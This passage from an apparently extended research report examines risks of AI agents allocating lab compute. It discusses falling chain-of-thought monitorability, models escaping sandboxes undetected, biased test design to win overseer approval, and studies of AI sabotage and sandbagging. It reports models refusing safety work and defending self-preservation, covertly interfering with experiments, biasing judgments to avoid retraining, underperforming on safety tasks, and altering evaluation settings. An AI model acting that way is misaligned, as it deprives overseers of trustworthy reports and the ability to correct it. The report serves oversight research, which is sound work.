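| In writing | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Latent, CODI | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 56.1 | 64.4 |

Written reasoning did best on mathematics. Latent reasoning beat it on commonsense questions, but the model that didn't reason at all beat both, so that result is weak evidence that latent reasoning helps. An allocator that chose by mathematics scores would keep written reasoning, which is the readable method.

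The choice might be different if the score also counted compute. A written chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, while a latent model takes far fewer steps. If the CODI version used half as much compute per answer as written reasoning, it would get 111 points per unit of compute on mathematics, compared with 62 for written reasoning. The sign of ρ can therefore depend on how the lab defines its score, even for the same models and test.

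Ferreira and colleagues also found that whether a model reasoned in words mattered less for monitoring than the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals. They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and tested how well various monitors could detect whether it changed the model's answer, without seeing the model's answer to the question without the hint. The most consistently successful monitor was a small classifier that read the model's internal numbers as the model answered, and it worked for both written and latent reasoning. Reading the text worked well for mathematics, where a model that copied the hint often gave an answer that didn't match its own working. It helped less with commonsense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer.

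*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) takes inspection further by comparing hidden states with written steps, then altering them to test whether the model's output changes predictably. Overseers of a latent model would therefore have some way to inspect its reasoning. But Ferreira and colleagues' classifier had learned from labelled examples of one known behaviour in a very small model. A person reading a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody thought to train a classifier for.

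### Commercial models have become harder to monitor

AISI defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One way to monitor a model is to read its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this as an imperfect but promising way to catch misbehaviour. They warned that the ability to monitor models this way could easily be lost, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Choosing which training methods get compute is one such decision.

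In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a reassuring early finding that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide anything there.

Six months later, the company's new model had much more control over its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which AISI told models to follow a constraint on what they wrote in their reasoning. Astra complied in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though its control weakened over longer stretches. Astra also wrote in a more compressed style and used more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Overall, OpenAI found that monitorability fell. Part of the reason could be that Astra writes less, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"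 has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting a significant drop at most output lengths.

Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. AISI tested models on competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning, and estimated that the problems Astra solves half the time would take a strong student 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. A later AISI study put the figure at about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider set of tasks, gave a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers behind that estimate had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. Because the wider set of tasks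 gave a similar result, contamination probably doesn't explain the whole jump.

OpenAI also found that Astra behaves better than Sol, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A lab could reasonably prefer Astra on both performance and conduct. But conduct is harder to verify in a model that reveals less, so the finding that Astra behaves better is not fully independent of the finding that it reveals less.

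People disagree about why monitorability fell. The Information reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, a design that processes the same text several times before producing a token, so more of its computation is hidden. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the decline doesn't depend on changes in architecture. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper. He has also warned against a race into unmonitorability. Tomek Korbak, the paper's first author, now works at OpenAI. He said that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training by reward, and that across a few generations of models, such control is strongly correlated with what they can do without written reasoning.

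Korbak's correlation is the closest thing to a measurement of ρ in leading models, and it suggests that ρ is negative. If OpenAI is right that greater ability itself reduces monitorability, an allocator that selects for ability will tend to reduce monitorability too, even if it never gives compute to an unusual architecture. But the correlation is across successive generations of models, which differ in size, data, training and much else, whereas ρ concerns rival candidates in the same project at the same time. The correlation may not hold among those candidates, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age but may be unrelated among children of the same age.

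The trend extends beyond one company. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, models tried to break out of a weakly protected sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off, and the 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of rounds in which the model refused to try. The rate for the newest model that AISI tested was 32 percent, so newer models are not always harder to monitor.

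### The case that readable methods win

There is a good argument that performance and readability go together on hard problems. A model of the standard design does a limited amount of calculation for each token. If a problem needs more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that models must therefore use a legible chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. On this view, studies of misleading reasoning exaggerate the problem by using easy tasks, for which the model didn't need the text. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which gives this view some support.

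The argument has two weaknesses as a prediction about allocators. First, what counts as sufficiently difficult can change. The measured limit on the mathematics a model can do without writing rose more than eightfold between Sol and Astra. Second, it assumes the standard design. A latent model feeds its hidden states back to itself, so its working memory isn't text, and an allocator free to fund other architectures could avoid the constraint altogether.

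Readable reasoning also helps researchers find out what went wrong. Claude Fable 5's working notes in InnovationEval showed that it was rerunning training in the hope of a lucky result, which its write-up barely mentioned. A lab that can read such notes is less likely to build on a lucky result. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped investigate the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

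These benefits could make readable methods better over a year of research, but they would appear as mistakes avoided and weeks saved, which a short trial doesn't record. Ease of oversight could therefore correlate positively with long-run progress but have zero or negative correlation with trial scores. An allocator that goes by trial scores would respond only to the correlation with those scores.

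A lab may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. The stage needs no labelled examples, and because it uses no monitor, the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. It improved monitorability in all three models they had deliberately degraded. In models they had not degraded, it made unsafe responses easier to predict. In the formula, a repair like this could raise the average of every candidate enough to offset the loss from selection, if the lab keeps applying it and it works at commercial scale.

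Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that his median estimate is that chain-of-thought monitoring will remain useful for about four to five years, longer than many of his colleagues in the field expect.

### DeepMind's policy and the missing measurements

Google DeepMind, whose agents control some research compute, says its policy is not to reward chains of thought in training. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu said that this leaves the agents' intentions unfiltered. *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay by Shah and Anca Dragan for the DeepMind Institute, argues that people can watch for scheming and deception by reading the chain of thought, and that developers must strive to keep this possible. The institute's essays give their authors' views, not official Google positions.

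The small Gemini run, in which silent hacks became more than three times as common, shows why such a policy is worth having. But the policy covers what happens within a training run, while an allocator chooses between runs. Suppose an agent tries 50 training methods, none of which rewards the chain of thought. The resulting models will still differ in how readable their reasoning is. If the agent keeps the ten with the best test results, the formula applies to readability as it does to any other trait. If ρ is negative, DeepMind could follow its policy fully and still end up with less readable models.

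No published study appears to have measured whether an AI allocator drifts towards opaque methods over repeated rounds, or to have estimated ρ for the rival candidates in a lab's own experiments. Evidence on written reasoning is mixed for small models. For commercial models it suggests a negative correlation, but only when comparing one generation with another. There is no comparable evidence of a trend for models that keep learning after release, private communication between agents, or model-generated data and rewards.

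A large lab could estimate ρ if it measured monitorability in the candidates it rejected as well as those it kept. Magnusson and colleagues did something similar when they trained models on the losing datasets to learn how often small trials pick the wrong one. A study of 25 candidates would miss a true correlation of −0.3 about two times in three, while a study of about 85 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. To measure drift as well, the lab would have to let an agent allocate compute over several generations and compare the results with those of human researchers and a random selection rule, each given the same candidates and budget.

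## How the choice of experiments shapes what overseers believe

In a lab that has delegated its experiments, the allocator may decide whether to measure how easy each candidate is to oversee. If so, it influences what people believe about a research direction as well as how much compute the direction gets. An allocator can mislead people without falsifying or hiding any result, by choosing tests whose accurate results tend to favour one conclusion. Economists and philosophers of science have studied this kind of influence in courts, companies and medicine.

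### A test designed to win approval

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines whether someone can get the decision they want more often just by choosing what evidence to gather, even if the decision-maker is rational and knows their motive. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to run, but must report its full outcome to the judge.

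The same numbers apply to a research lab. Suppose an allocator proposes to scale up a research direction. The direction is safe to scale if people could still inspect and correct the full-size models, and everyone agrees that this has a probability of 0.3. The overseer approves a direction if the probability that it is safe, given the test result, is at least 0.5, so without a test the overseer would reject this one.

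A fully informative test passes every safe direction and fails every unsafe one, so it wins approval 30 percent of the time. The allocator can do better with a test that passes every safe direction and also 3/7 of the unsafe ones. The chance of a pass is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and the probability that a direction is safe, given that it passed, is

0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This just meets the overseer's standard, so the overseer approves every direction that passes, or 60 percent of the total. For 100 such directions, the results are:

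| Test | Safe directions approved | Unsafe directions approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully informative | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Passes 3/7 of unsafe directions | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The overseer in this example knows that the test passes 3/7 of unsafe directions, knows why the allocator chose that test, and calculates the probability correctly. Approval is reasonable under a standard of 0.5, which treats a wrong approval as being as bad as a wrong rejection. But with the lenient test the overseer makes 70 correct decisions, the same number as with no test.

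The allocator can choose how a test spreads the overseer's beliefs but can't raise their average, because the probabilities after the test must average out to the probability before it (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). In the lenient test, a failure lowers the probability to zero, where the overseer would have said no anyway, and a pass raises it exactly to the standard for approval. A higher standard limits this, because the highest approval rate any test can produce is 0.3 divided by the standard. With a standard of 0.9, the limit is 33 percent, and the test can pass only one in 21 unsafe directions.

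The allocator gains only because the overseer's decision is all or nothing. Suppose the overseer instead gave each direction 100 GPU-hours multiplied by its probability of being safe. Under the lenient test, a direction would get 50 hours 60 percent of the time. Under the informative test, it would get 100 hours 30 percent of the time. Both average 30 hours, so the allocator would have no reason to prefer the lenient test.

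### The incentive needs no hidden motive

Neither the prosecutor's reasons for wanting a conviction nor an allocator's reasons for wanting approval would affect the mathematics. A developer might reward an agent for each project that people approve, because approval is a convenient sign of a good proposal. Over 100 proposals, an agent that happened to use the lenient test would earn 60 rewards, and one that used the informative test would earn 30. Training on those rewards would favour the lenient test even if the agent had no preference for unsafe models and no idea what the overseer believed. A company that tried several agents and kept the one with the most approved projects would select for the same behaviour.

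Rewarding success instead of approval may not help. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each approved direction that seems to succeed at full size. Unsafe directions seem to succeed unless someone discovers the problem, which happens with probability q and costs the agent c points. Compared with the informative test, the lenient test adds 30 unsafe directions, which are worth

30 × [(1 − q) − q × c]

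points in total. This is positive whenever q is less than 1/(1 + c). If the penalty equals the reward, the lenient test pays unless people discover at least half of the problems. With a penalty of 9 points, they would have to discover at least a tenth. In hard-to-oversee directions, people are especially likely to miss problems, so the penalty may have to be very large to remove the incentive.

An incentive doesn't prove that agents behave this way, and applying the prosecutor example to AI agents is an inference. The closest behaviour in the studies of research agents was cruder: reporting lucky reruns, as both agents did in InnovationEval. Whether models also skew research on purpose is a separate question.

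In the post *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts that people could apply the model precisely, and expects that in most cases it would be practically impossible to define all the possible states of the world. A real lab doesn't know that 30 percent of its directions are safe, so nobody could calculate the 3/7. But an agent that learns from rewards doesn't have to calculate it, because it can drift by trial and error towards tests that win approval.

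### When the overseer knows less than the agent

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows exactly how the investigation works, but a manager who reviews dozens of plans a week may not have time to find out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a principal and an agent each try to learn how good the available projects are, and succeed with probabilities E and e. A principal who succeeds picks the project she likes best. If only the agent succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and the principal approves it, because their interests agree well enough that his favourite is better for her than no project. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could have refused. Before the cost of her own research, the principal can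 expect a benefit of

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, and α (alpha) is the average fraction of B that she gets from the agent's favourite.

Suppose a manager understands 20 percent of the choices properly and an AI agent understands 90 percent. The agent effectively makes 72 percent of the decisions (0.8 × 0.9), even though every project carries the manager's approval. If α is 0.6, the manager gets 63 percent of the possible benefit. If the manager understood 40 percent of the choices, that benefit would rise to 72 percent.

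Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift real authority to the agent. A principal learns less about each subordinate's work when there are more subordinates, and reviews proposals more briefly before approving them when a product will become obsolete sooner. AI agents add to the overload by producing more plans, and competition between labs adds to the urgency.

This loss of control has a benefit in the model, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate. A firm therefore does best when its managers are slightly overloaded and can't interfere too much. That benefit is probably smaller with AI agents, because a company can set their effort through training and budgets. More worrying for oversight, an agent whose interests differ enough from the principal's does better by withholding information that would help her investigate. An AI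 agent rewarded for approvals could have the same incentive to write plans that are hard to check.

### Limiting which projects an agent may choose

The principal could instead set rules in advance and let the agent choose freely within them. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, studied a principal who decides which projects to permit. She can verify the features of the project that the agent chooses, but doesn't know which other projects were available.

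Permitting every project that would do the overseer more good than harm is usually too lenient. Suppose an agent can always pursue project A, which is worth 10 to the agent and 1 to the overseer, and can sometimes pursue project B instead, which is worth 8 to the agent and 4 to the overseer. If the overseer permits both, the agent always chooses A. If the overseer forbids A, the agent chooses B when it can and nothing otherwise. Forbidding A is better for the overseer if B is available more than a quarter of the time, even though A would benefit the overseer.

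The more projects the agent has to choose from, the stricter the rule should be. An example in Armstrong and Vickers's 2008 working paper of the same title gives a formula for this. A project's value to the agent, u, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its value to the principal, v, is independent of u and equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The number of available projects follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model of random counts, with average μ (mu). A principal who cares only about v should permit a project if v is at least

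r(u) = μu / (4 + μu)

For the projects the agent likes most, with u = 1, the minimum is 0.33 if two projects are available on average, 0.71 if there are ten and 0.93 if there are fifty. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that suits both sides, so the principal loses less by insisting on such a project. AI agents greatly increase the number of options, which is a reason to tighten the rules even though overloaded reviewers may want to relax them.

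The rule can be more lenient if projects that are good for the agent also tend to be good for the principal. In a research lab, this depends on whether methods that score well also tend to be easy to oversee. If they tend to be harder to oversee, the agent should get less freedom.

This approach needs a principal who can verify the value of the chosen project. A lab can easily verify test scores, but it may not know how hard a new kind of model is to oversee until it has trained one at full size. The principal also has to keep to the rules. If the agent reports that it has no permitted project, the principal will be tempted to permit A after all, and an agent that expects this has less reason to look for B.

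According to the working paper, having the agent list every option for the principal to choose from fails when the principal doesn't know how many options there are, because the agent can leave some out. Requiring a minimum number of options doesn't help if the agent can invent extra ones that are slightly worse than its favourite.

### How funding biased heart research

In medicine, the allocation of money seems to have misled a whole field. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) examines research on drugs for arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. Arrhythmias set off most heart attacks, so many cardiologists believed that suppressing them would prevent heart attacks. Researchers disagreed about how to test this. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs made heartbeats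 regular, which took days or weeks.

Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure, without attacking Lown's group. One researcher, Robert Winkle, lost his contracts after he found potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies. The researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised the US Food and Drug Administration. The quick measure gradually became the standard, even among researchers who had no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

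Holman and Bruner argue that the companies changed which honest researchers got the most work done, and didn't need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. In AI research, a short training run resembles the quick measure, and an allocator that keeps funding methods with good early scores plays a role similar to that of the companies.

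Holman and Bruner also built a simulation in which funding had no effect on anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The success rate is 45 percent with the drug and 50 percent without it. Each researcher's method shifts the success rates they observe, so some methods make the drug look better than it is. The researchers share results with their neighbours in a network and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Occasionally one of them leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of a remaining researcher, most likely one of the more productive ones.

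A company then funds everyone whose method makes the drug look good enough, so they can run more trials. Researchers normally run between 50 and 100 trials a round, and in one version funding adds another 100. Someone who goes from 75 trials to 175 becomes 2.3 times as likely to pass their method on to a newcomer. In the simulations, even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered the likelihood further. Funding had no such effect when all researchers used the same method, because the company had no differences in method to select for.

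Adding an independent funder made matters worse if the funder supported the most productive researchers, since many of them owed their productivity to the company. It helped considerably if the funder ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity. A research manager could make the same mistake as the funder that counted those trials if they expanded the direction with the most results without checking how much compute an agent had already given it.

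### Selecting among honest results

The tobacco industry also influenced which results people heard about. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models two of its tactics. In *selective sharing*, a propagandist publicises independent studies that support the industry. In *biased production*, the propagandist runs its own honest studies and publishes only the favourable ones.

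In their model, scientists test a new treatment that works slightly more often than the old one, which succeeds half the time. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who passes on genuine results, but only those that favour the old treatment. In many simulations, the scientists reached the right conclusion while the policy makers became almost certain of the wrong one.

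Small studies made this much easier. If the new treatment succeeds 55 percent of the time, a study of 10 patients has a 26 percent chance of fewer than five successes, which makes the treatment look worse than the old one. The chance of a misleading result falls to 13 percent with 100 patients and to less than 0.1 percent with 1,000. A propagandist with the resources to treat 1,000 patients does best by running 1,000 studies of one patient each, then publishing the roughly 450 failures and none of the successes. An allocator that runs hundreds of small trials similarly produces many genuine results that support opposite conclusions.

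The policy makers in this model take each result at face value, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge allows for how the evidence was produced. Kamenica and Gentzkow also analysed a lobby group that pays for research to influence a rational politician, who sets a policy on a scale instead of approving or rejecting it. The lobby did best by funding either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely its preferred policy followed the public interest. If real lobbies pay for biased studies, one explanation is that their audience doesn't fully correct for the bias. Real overseers probably fall between the two models, correcting for some of the bias but not all of it.

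Research can also mislead when nobody selects among its results. Weatherall and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings helped the industry by drawing attention to a cause other than smoking. An allocator could similarly fund careful studies of one safety question and leave a more important one unstudied.

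### Disclosure, independent tests and silence

Full disclosure is the obvious remedy for selective reporting. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, policy makers formed very accurate beliefs when a journalist passed on every result instead of one result from each side. A lab could benefit similarly by requiring the allocator to report every run, as long as someone reads the reports or summarises them without bias.

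But disclosure applies only to evidence that exists. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example reports everything and still wins 60 percent of cases. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial's design before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide failures or change the design later. But an allocator could register the lenient test, run it as planned and still win approval 60 percent of the time.

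The overseer could choose the test instead. With a fully informative test, the overseer would approve only the 30 safe directions. This works only if such a test exists, the overseer can recognise it and the lab will pay for it. A small trial may not be informative enough.

A weaker check of the overseer's own can help, but it helps less if the allocator expects it. Suppose the check passes every safe direction and catches half of the unsafe ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the allocator's test. If the allocator doesn't expect the check, approvals fall from 60 to 45 in every 100, and two-thirds of the approved directions are safe. If the allocator does expect it, it can relax its own test to pass 6/7 of unsafe directions. Half of those then get through the overseer's check, so 3/7 of unsafe directions pass both tests and the overseer again approves 60 directions, half of them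 unsafe. The check has to catch more than 4/7 of the unsafe directions by itself to bring approvals below 60 when the allocator adapts in this way.

The overseer could also refuse any direction whose safety is uncertain. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a decision-maker can force full disclosure by committing to the persuader's least-preferred decision whenever any doubt remains. The overseer would have to keep to this policy even when a promising direction was 95 percent likely to be safe. If no test could remove all doubt, the lab would approve nothing.

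In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a more hopeful conclusion about people who can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose an allocator knows how easy a direction is to oversee, on a scale from 1 to 10 with every score equally likely, and can either prove the score or say nothing. If every allocator said nothing, the overseer would assume the average, 5.5, so an allocator with a 10 would reveal it. The average among silent allocators would then be 5, so an allocator with a 9 would reveal that too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only allocators with a 1 stay silent, and the overseer can infer their score from the silence.

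Unravelling requires an overseer who draws the right conclusion from silence and an allocator that can easily prove its score. The overseer also has to know that the allocator has a score to reveal. If the allocator measures the score only half the time and can't prove when it hasn't, its silence may just mean that it has no score to report. The overseer's best estimate after silence is then about 4.6, so an allocator with a score of 4 or less does better by saying nothing. A company could prevent this by making the measurement compulsory.

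Even complete unravelling wouldn't solve the problem of the lenient test. Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed a version of their model in which the persuader sees the result privately and may hide it but can't lie about it. As long as the decision-maker knows which test the persuader ran, the outcomes are the same as in the original model. The allocator would reveal whether each direction passed, and the overseer would still approve 60 in every 100.

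## Whether models skew research on purpose, and whether auditors notice

An agent rewarded for approvals could drift towards lenient tests without preferring any particular result. A model could also skew research because it prefers a certain outcome, for instance if it objects to an experiment that would change how later models behave. Researchers call deliberately spoiling work *sabotage* and deliberately underperforming *sandbagging*.

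The size of this risk depends on whether a model would skew research without being asked, whether it could do so convincingly if instructed to, and whether anyone would notice. Each of these needs separate evidence. Tests of ability usually instruct the model to misbehave, so they provide little evidence about what it would choose to do, and a model that behaves well in every test may still be capable of sabotage.

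### Would a model do it unasked?

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AISI tested whether models skew research on purpose. Four models acted as research assistants in simulated AI companies, while another model played the staff and produced the tools' responses. The tasks involved monitoring or changing the behaviour of an AI model, such as making it less inclined to preserve itself. In some cases, that model was the assistant itself. Every task gave the assistant chances to do the job badly on purpose.

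Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged runs and judged every run in it to be a false alarm.

Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5, often openly refused to help. They objected much more often to safety research, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy, than to ordinary research, such as improving its mathematics. Sometimes they argued that a model's self-preservation was worth keeping in certain circumstances, and sometimes that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training without proper human approval. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to format some text for the AISI study.

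An open refusal does little harm to oversight, because people can see it and give the work to someone else. But these refusals show that some models respond differently to research depending on its purpose. Without refusing anything, an allocator with the same leanings could rank the experiments it disfavored a little lower and give a plausible reason each time. Souly and colleagues didn't test for this, and their results are not evidence that it happens.

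Their scenarios also looked like tests. Without written reasoning, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned in 13 percent of cases that it might be in a test, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27 percent. When asked directly, both could usually tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, largely because the stakes were unusually high. A model that sabotages only when confident of escaping detection would probably have passed these tests.

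*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also found no spontaneous sabotage, but models sometimes continued sabotage when the researchers gave them a record of work in which it had already begun. This account relies on the summary of the study in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026).

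*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports unprompted sabotage, found in a search aimed at finding failures. It describes a scenario in which a model works as a research agent at an AI company, and the team has overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. Each of 12 models went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs, and in one of them it admitted this only when the project lead asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6 made one undisclosed change. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs, although many of them blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team.

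These figures don't measure how often models sabotage real work. Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario until it produced interesting behavior, mostly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different scenario might have led a different model to sabotage. Twelve of Gemini's 20 runs also included a remark that it might be in a test. For any one model, 20 runs without sabotage are compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 percent in that scenario.

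Lynch and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models, which is closer to an allocator's job. They collected 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, and asked various models whether it had followed the instruction, so the right answer was always no. When told that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 86 percent of 90 calls. When told that a "yes" would do so, it answered wrongly in 17 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's error rates under the same two conditions were 74 and 3 percent.

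The records were identical in both versions, so the consequences for training were changing the judges' answers to a factual question. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were wrong in only 1 to 14 percent of calls under the first prompt, but the records concerned surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, which Claude models may be especially inclined to defend. A stricter definition of following an instruction cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7 percent, mainly because the model then declined to answer. If a lab uses AI judges to score its experiments, biased labels could change which research directions look successful, even if the allocator reading the scores is unbiased.

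### Weak effort and company monitoring

Evidence from inside OpenAI may matter more for allocation than any of these scenarios. According to Shenoy and colleagues, the company's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) documents cases in which models withheld help from internal safety research without saying so. GPT-6 Astra also completed fewer coding tasks presented as safety research than matched tasks presented differently. Much of the gap remained after the company excluded open refusals and runs in which the model said it meant to hold back.

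The remaining gap could reflect an intention that the model didn't write down, or an unintended habit from training. Either could mislead an honest allocator. If agents put less effort into one of two equally promising research directions and complete fewer of its trials, that direction is more likely to look weaker at the next review.

In a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1 in internal use. The model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, and it did so to finish a user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own.

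Anthropic has nevertheless become less confident about its models in general. Its April report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), listed undermining safety research among the ways a model could cause serious harm, and rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

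The August report argues that current models are probably bad at hiding what they do. If so, the absence of visible sabotage is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic accepts that many of its other conclusions would fail if models were better at hiding than it believes. In his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice sabotage. Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Mowshowitz expects deliberate sandbagging to come to light over time, but not underperformance from a lack of motivation, which he thinks already exists to some degree. OpenAI's results on matched coding tasks are consistent with this second kind of underperformance.

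On July 19, 2026, around the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed evaluation settings, according to the company's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). The independent evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which is very different from wanting to steer research in a particular direction. Still, agents interfered with research without being told to, and a changed evaluation can mislead an allocator whatever the motive.

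Tests before release can miss such behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. The news site Transformer reports that Astra mentions being in an evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this limits what its tests can show about the model.

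The evidence shows that some models' effort and judgments can depend on what the research is for, but it doesn't show a model pursuing its own research agenda in real work.

### Could a model do it if told to?

*Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (Gasteiger, 2025) describes early experiments in which Anthropic told Claude models to do machine-learning tasks badly without an AI monitor noticing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could lower its results to roughly the level of its predecessor while raising little suspicion. However, the team had put much more work into improving the attack than into the monitor, and people could still recognise the sandbagging fairly often.

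A preliminary experiment came closer to testing allocation decisions. AI judges read a written justification for each of two solutions and predicted which solution would score higher. When a model wrote misleading justifications, the judges' accuracy fell sharply, and weaker judges did worst. A manager who chooses between projects by reading agents' proposals is in a similar position.

Gasteiger didn't consider the models of the time dangerous, because they could not yet distinguish well between tasks where people can easily measure success and tasks where they can't. A developer can train away underperformance on tasks whose outcomes it can measure, so a dangerous model would have to work properly on those and hold back only on the others. A model with that skill could do the most damage in research directions that are hard to oversee.

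Later work has moved from single tasks to the training of new models. Shenoy and colleagues summarise *RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026), in which researchers gave agents a hidden goal and had them work on training a successor. Some agents gave the successor unwanted properties without harming its performance on its main task, and some evaded monitors that read the record of their actions. Monitors that could also read the agents' reasoning did better.

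That advantage may not last. OpenAI reports that Astra could evade the company's reasoning monitors when testers told it to, though perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Astra still behaved better than Sol overall, so this ability did not come with a greater tendency to break rules.

### Would auditors notice?

Shenoy and colleagues, most of whom work at Redwood Research, ran the most complete test so far of whether people can catch sabotage across an entire research project. They used a human expert in place of a future AI saboteur because current models can't carry out every kind of research task alone.

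Colleagues chose ten new questions in AI safety, each answerable in under two weeks, and set the compute budgets. The expert first investigated every question honestly and then, knowing the results, produced 12 sabotaged investigations of nine of the questions, each meant to reach a wrong main conclusion. Together they contained 33 deliberate flaws, 17 of them major, meaning that nobody could recover the right conclusion without correcting them.

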